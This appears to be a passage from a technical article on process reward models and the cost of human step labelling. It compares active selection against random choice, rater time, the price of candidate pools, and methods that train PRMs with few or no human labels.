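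Suppose accuracy, in percent, rises in a straight line with the number *n* of solutions labelled per problem (the numbers here are invented):

random: 40 + 0.10 × *n*

selected: 40 + 0.26 × *n*

Accuracy is 53% with 50 selected solutions per problem, and it takes 130 random ones to match that. Selection reduces the number of solutions needed by a factor of 2.6 at every level of accuracy, because the lines for selected and random solutions start from the same point.

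But reward models usually gain less from each additional label than from the one before. Suppose instead that accuracy starts at 40% with one solution per problem, and that each doubling of the data adds 2 points with random solutions and 5.2 points with selected ones. The slopes still differ by a factor of 2.6, but the saving in labels now grows with the dataset.

| Selected solutions per problem | Random solutions needed, straight line | Random solutions needed, equal gain per doubling |
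|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 37 |
| 8 | 21 | 223 |

The savings in the last column are implausibly large. If each doubling adds the same amount and the saving really is 2.6-fold throughout, the two lines are parallel, and the selected data is ahead at every size by

2 × log₂ 2.6 ≈ 2.8 points

Lightman explained the figure as doing equally well with perhaps 2.6 times less data, so the team probably meant a constant saving. The parallel lines also show how a 2.6-fold saving can look like a small improvement, because when accuracy rises slowly with more labels, a project can remove more than half of them and lose only a few points of accuracy.

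### The shortfall at 200 solutions per problem

The PRM trained on the largest selected set, with 200 solutions per problem, fell slightly below the trend. Lightman and colleagues suggest that 200 is too large a share of the 1,000 candidates, so the chosen solutions are not diverse enough for selection to help as much. Labelling all 1,000 would involve no selection and so save no effort.

Easy problems may also have contributed. At this size the rule requires 160 wrong solutions per problem, and a generator that solves a problem more than 84% of the time will usually produce fewer than 160 wrong solutions in 1,000 attempts. Solutions with right answers then have to fill the remaining places.

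The figure of 2.6 therefore applies only when the pool is much larger than the set a project will label. PRM800K has about six solutions per problem, so OpenAI probably labelled only a small part of its pool, although the pool's size is not public.

### Retraining the selector

Lightman and colleagues also tried selecting in several rounds, retraining the selector between rounds on all the labels collected so far. The process was unstable, and they could not find out why. The resulting PRMs were no better than those from a single round. They still expect some form of retraining to help, but say they have no concrete evidence.

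One possible cause is the skew described in the previous section. It could lead a retrained selector to score clumsier solutions highest, which would make the next round less useful. This is conjecture, and a coding or tuning problem could have had the same effect.

OpenAI retrained its PRM between the ten generations of PRM800K data collection and had no comparison group of randomly chosen solutions. The 2.6-fold estimate comes from a single round with much smaller models and a fixed 80/20 mix, so it is weak evidence of how much labelling effort selection saved in collecting PRM800K.

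The choice of labeller matters too. The large PRM was trained on PRM800K, most of which OpenAI had chosen by a similar rule, so its training data included many convincing mistakes. This may have made its labels unusually good on the selected solutions. But it labelled steps without the answer key. If it missed the error in a wrong-answer solution, it marked every step as correct, whereas a rater who knew the right answer would have kept looking.

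### From solutions to rater time

Raters are paid for their time, so the saving that matters to a project is

saving in time = saving in solutions × (time per random solution / time per selected solution)

Under the first-error rule, a rater can stop early at an obvious slip but has to read further to reach a subtle late error. If, for example, a rater reads ten steps of a selected solution and six of a random one, the 2.6-fold saving in solutions becomes about a 1.6-fold saving in steps (2.6 × 6/10).

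The rater who graded the common-factor solution described earlier took about 40 seconds per label. The table uses that rate to convert steps into minutes for the basic case, then changes one assumption at a time. All the step counts are illustrative.

| Assumption | Minutes per random solution | Minutes per selected solution | Saving in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 steps read against 10 | 4.0 | 6.7 | 1.6-fold |
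| 2 extra minutes to understand each problem | 6.0 | 8.7 | 1.8-fold |
| Steps in selected solutions take 25% longer | 4.0 | 8.3 | 1.2-fold |
| 14 steps read in random solutions | 9.3 | 6.7 | 3.6-fold |

The last row describes a strong generator. Most of its random solutions are right, so raters have to read them to the end, and selection could save more time than you would estimate from the number of solutions alone. The saving is smallest on hard problems, where random solutions tend to go wrong early and selected ones late.

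PRM800K records how long the rater spent on each solution and, for phase 2, how highly the PRM had scored it. A researcher could use these records, without any new grading, to check whether convincing solutions take raters longer.

### A test with two nurses

Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of selected and random solutions in which people labelled the steps. The closest test with human raters comes from medicine. In *An active learning-enabled annotation system for clinical named entity recognition* (Chen, Lask and colleagues, 2017), two nurses marked the medical problems, treatments and tests mentioned in clinical notes. Each nurse spent 120 minutes on random sentences and, a week later, 120 minutes on sentences chosen by an algorithm. The algorithm grouped similar sentences and, from each of the highest-ranked groups, took the one the model was least certain about.

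In a simulation that assumed every word took the same time to annotate, selecting sentences worked better than choosing them at random. With about 7,200 words of training text, the model scored 0.713 when the sentences were selected and 0.696 when they were random. The results were mixed when nurses did the annotation.

| | Sentences annotated | Words per sentence | Words per minute | Model's final score |
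|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse 1, random | 655 | 12 | 68 | 0.680 |
| Nurse 1, selected | 232 | 27 | 53 | 0.666 |
| Nurse 2, random | 651 | 11 | 62 | 0.682 |
| Nurse 2, selected | 240 | 27 | 54 | 0.691 |

A model trained on about 240 selected sentences was roughly as good as one trained on 650 random ones, a 2.7-fold saving in sentences that is close to OpenAI's figure. But selection saved no labelling time overall, because it helped with one nurse and hurt with the other. The selected sentences were more than twice as long as the random ones, and the nurses also read them more slowly.

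Two people are too few to settle the question. Both nurses worked on the random sentences first, so practice may have helped them with the selected ones. Marking terms in a sentence is also a different task from checking an argument. But the study shows that a large saving in the number of items labelled can disappear when effort is measured in time.

Chen and colleagues propose predicting how long each item will take to label and including this in the selection rule. In step grading, a team could estimate the reading time from the number and length of the steps, then rank solutions by expected benefit per minute. That would favour a convincing eight-step solution over an equally convincing 20-step one.

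A proper test with step labels would mix selected and random solutions in each rater's queue, so that practice and fatigue affected both equally. After the raters had spent the same number of hours on each kind, the researchers would train one PRM on each set and compare the two PRMs.

### The cost of the pool

Selection also means generating and scoring many solutions that no rater will see. Suppose each candidate is 400 tokens long, and generating and scoring it costs $2 per million tokens. A pool of 1,000 candidates then costs $0.80 per problem. If raters grade six of them, the pool adds 13 cents to the cost of each graded solution. A rater who is paid $40 an hour and takes 6.7 minutes per solution costs about $4.50 per solution, so the pool adds about 3% to the cost of grading.

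Generating candidates costs more with reasoning models, which can write very long traces. At 20,000 tokens per candidate, the same pool costs $40 per problem, or $6.67 for each graded solution, which is more than the rater costs per solution. A project could reduce this cost by sampling fewer candidates, but the solutions it selected would then be less convincing.

A large pool is also hard to justify when a model supplies the labels. If the labelling model writes 3,000 tokens to check a solution, the check costs 0.6 cents at the same price per token. The $0.80 spent on 1,000 short candidates would pay for labels on about 133 random solutions to the same problem. ActPRM, the uncertainty-based method described earlier, avoided this expense by keeping more than half of its pool, so it generated fewer than two candidates for each one it labelled.

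### Savings counted in different units

Published savings are hard to compare because researchers count different things. Duan and colleagues report that ActPRM halved the number of labelled solutions, but they report much larger savings in the tokens that labelling models had to write. They estimate that the final version of ActPRM used 20% as many of these tokens as its rival UniversalPRM and 6% as many as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

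Most of that larger saving can't come from selection. According to the paper's abstract, ActPRM kept 60% of the candidates in its second experiment, so selection reduced the number of labels by a factor of about 1.7. The savings in tokens are about 5-fold and 17-fold, so the rest must come from other differences, such as the labelling method. ActPRM had one reasoning model check each solution. UniversalPRM combined the verdicts from several prompts, and the Qwen team used many rollouts as well as a model's verdicts.

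A more efficient labelling method can save far more than selection does. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) labels a step by how much it raises the model's own probability of the correct answer relative to plausible wrong answers. Compared with rollouts, this cut the time to build a dataset by 84% (about 6-fold) and the tokens generated by 98% (about 50-fold).

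*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark of failures when people and AI systems share control of a task, gives a smaller estimate. The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify what had gone wrong in each trace. It reached a score of 0.65 with either 300 traces chosen by uncertainty or 400 chosen at random. The advantage disappeared as the labelled set grew.

| Source | Reported saving | Unit | Labels from | Compared with |
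|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | 2.6-fold | Solutions | Large PRM | Random choice |
| Duan and colleagues | 2-fold | Solutions | Reasoning model | Labelling the whole pool |
| Duan and colleagues | 5-fold and 17-fold | Estimated labelling tokens | Reasoning model | Two other projects |
| *TRACE* | 1.3-fold | Traces | Existing labelled pool | Random choice |
| Lee and colleagues | 6-fold | Construction time | Model's own probabilities | Rollouts |
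| Lee and colleagues | 50-fold | Tokens | Model's own probabilities | Rollouts |
| Chen and colleagues | None overall | Rater minutes | Two nurses | Random choice |

In comparisons with random choice that counted items, selection reduced the number needed by a factor of 1.3 to 2.6. The only comparison that measured people's time found no consistent saving. Selection can also save training computation without saving any labelling, as the 10% subset selected by Li and colleagues did.

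### Training with few human labels

Since 2023, researchers have found ways to train PRMs with far fewer human labels than OpenAI used. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained ThinkPRM, which writes out its reasoning about each step before judging it. They had a reasoning model write checks of solutions from PRM800K and kept only the checks that matched the human label on every step. They stopped at 1,000 checks, which covered about 8,000 step labels. Training their largest model on these took 4.5 hours on a single GPU.

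ThinkPRM scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench than ordinary PRMs that gave only a score and had trained on all of PRM800K (712,000 labels by the ThinkPRM paper's count). It also did better on physics and programming problems, although its training data was all mathematics.

The hours that selection saves depend on how many labels a project needs. At 40 seconds per label, 712,000 labels take about 7,900 hours and 8,000 labels take 89 hours. Reducing the number of labels by a factor of 2.6 would save about 4,900 hours on the larger job but only 55 on the smaller one, where a team might not think it worth building a selector.

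However, the figure of 8,000 counts only the labels behind the checks that passed. A project starting from scratch would also need labels for the solutions on which no check matched. These solutions are probably the hardest, and the filter drops them, so ThinkPRM never trains on cases where the reasoning model is consistently wrong. OpenAI's rule sends such cases to raters. ThinkPRM also takes more compute to run, since it typically writes between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to check a solution, while an ordinary PRM reads the solution once.

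### Training with no human labels

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, replaced both the raters and the answer key with repeated checks by a language model. The model checked each of about 64,000 solutions 16 times, roughly a million checks in total, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. The resulting PRM scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 66.4 for a PRM trained on labels from a checker that could see the correct answer. The researchers think that seeing the answer made the checker too ready to accept faulty steps in solutions with right answers and to reject sound steps in solutions with wrong answers.

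*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* goes further by using a model's probabilities instead of its written verdicts. The method inserts a mark for "correct" or "incorrect" after each step and measures the probability a language model assigns to those marks. It tries different positions for the first error and scores several solutions together, which makes the probabilities more reliable. A PRM then learns to predict the most plausible positions. Training took 5.5 hours, compared with 4.25 hours for a supervised PRM on the same data.

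When the two PRMs chose among eight solutions to each problem, the unsupervised one averaged 60.1% over three sets of problems and the supervised one averaged 60.0%. This test separates PRMs poorly, because all the others in the comparison scored between 60.0% and 60.8%. The unsupervised PRM was weaker at finding errors, averaging about 48 on ProcessBench, compared with the 57.5 that Duan and colleagues got by training a different base model on PRM800K's labels.

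The unsupervised PRM also trained on the solutions in PRM800K, without their labels. OpenAI had chosen most of those solutions with a PRM trained on human labels, so human grading still influenced the training data. It is unclear whether randomly chosen solutions would have worked as well.

For tasks outside mathematics, a general model may be able to grade steps without further training. In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used Jev 1.13, a model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities. They asked it whether each step of an attempt at a household or shopping task made progress, and used the answers as rewards in reinforcement learning. This raised a small agent's success rate from 66.3% to 90.0% on the household tasks and from 59.1% to 72.2% on the shopping tasks. The questions cost less than $20 per training run.

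The method still needed some adjustment for each task. The untrained shopping agent usually chose the wrong options and bought the wrong products, so choosing options and buying got low scores. Rewarding the highest-scoring steps would have taught it to keep browsing. Fan and colleagues therefore compared each action only with others of the same type, such as purchases with other purchases. They also told the model whether the attempt had succeeded.

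Their results don't show that such a model could replace raters in mathematics. A step can seem to make progress and still be false, as in the ball-exchange problem. They also don't know what data Jev 1.13 was trained on, so it may have learned from human judgments that someone else paid for.

### Where people still grade

The methods that avoid human labels still use them for testing, often through ProcessBench. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also uses human labels as the standard and finds that labels from rollouts agree poorly with them, regardless of the number of rollouts or the model's capability. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), automatic step labels can still be worse than human ones, but keeping only those that different methods agree on makes them more reliable.

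Projects also use people to audit a sample of automatic labels. Rahman and colleagues graded 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's verdicts. They agreed with the majority verdict of the 16 checks on 89% of steps and with a single check on 76%. For *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a PRM for systems that search for documents before answering, the researchers graded 50 attempts and agreed with the model's step labels 84% of the time. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, audit 500 more. Experts still grade university-level and olympiad proofs, as in the projects described earlier, because models miss too many errors.

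Selection can't help much with an audit of how often the labels are wrong, because that needs a random sample, but it could help a project decide which automatic labels people should correct. With 16 checks per step, for example, the project could send raters the steps on which the checks split nine to seven and accept the unanimous ones. If raters spend two minutes on each step and change the label on a third of the split ones, each correction takes six minutes on average. If only 2% of the unanimous labels are wrong, finding one by grading those steps at random takes an average of 100 minutes. The errors that all 16 checks miss would remain in the training data, as confident mistakes do with ActPRM.
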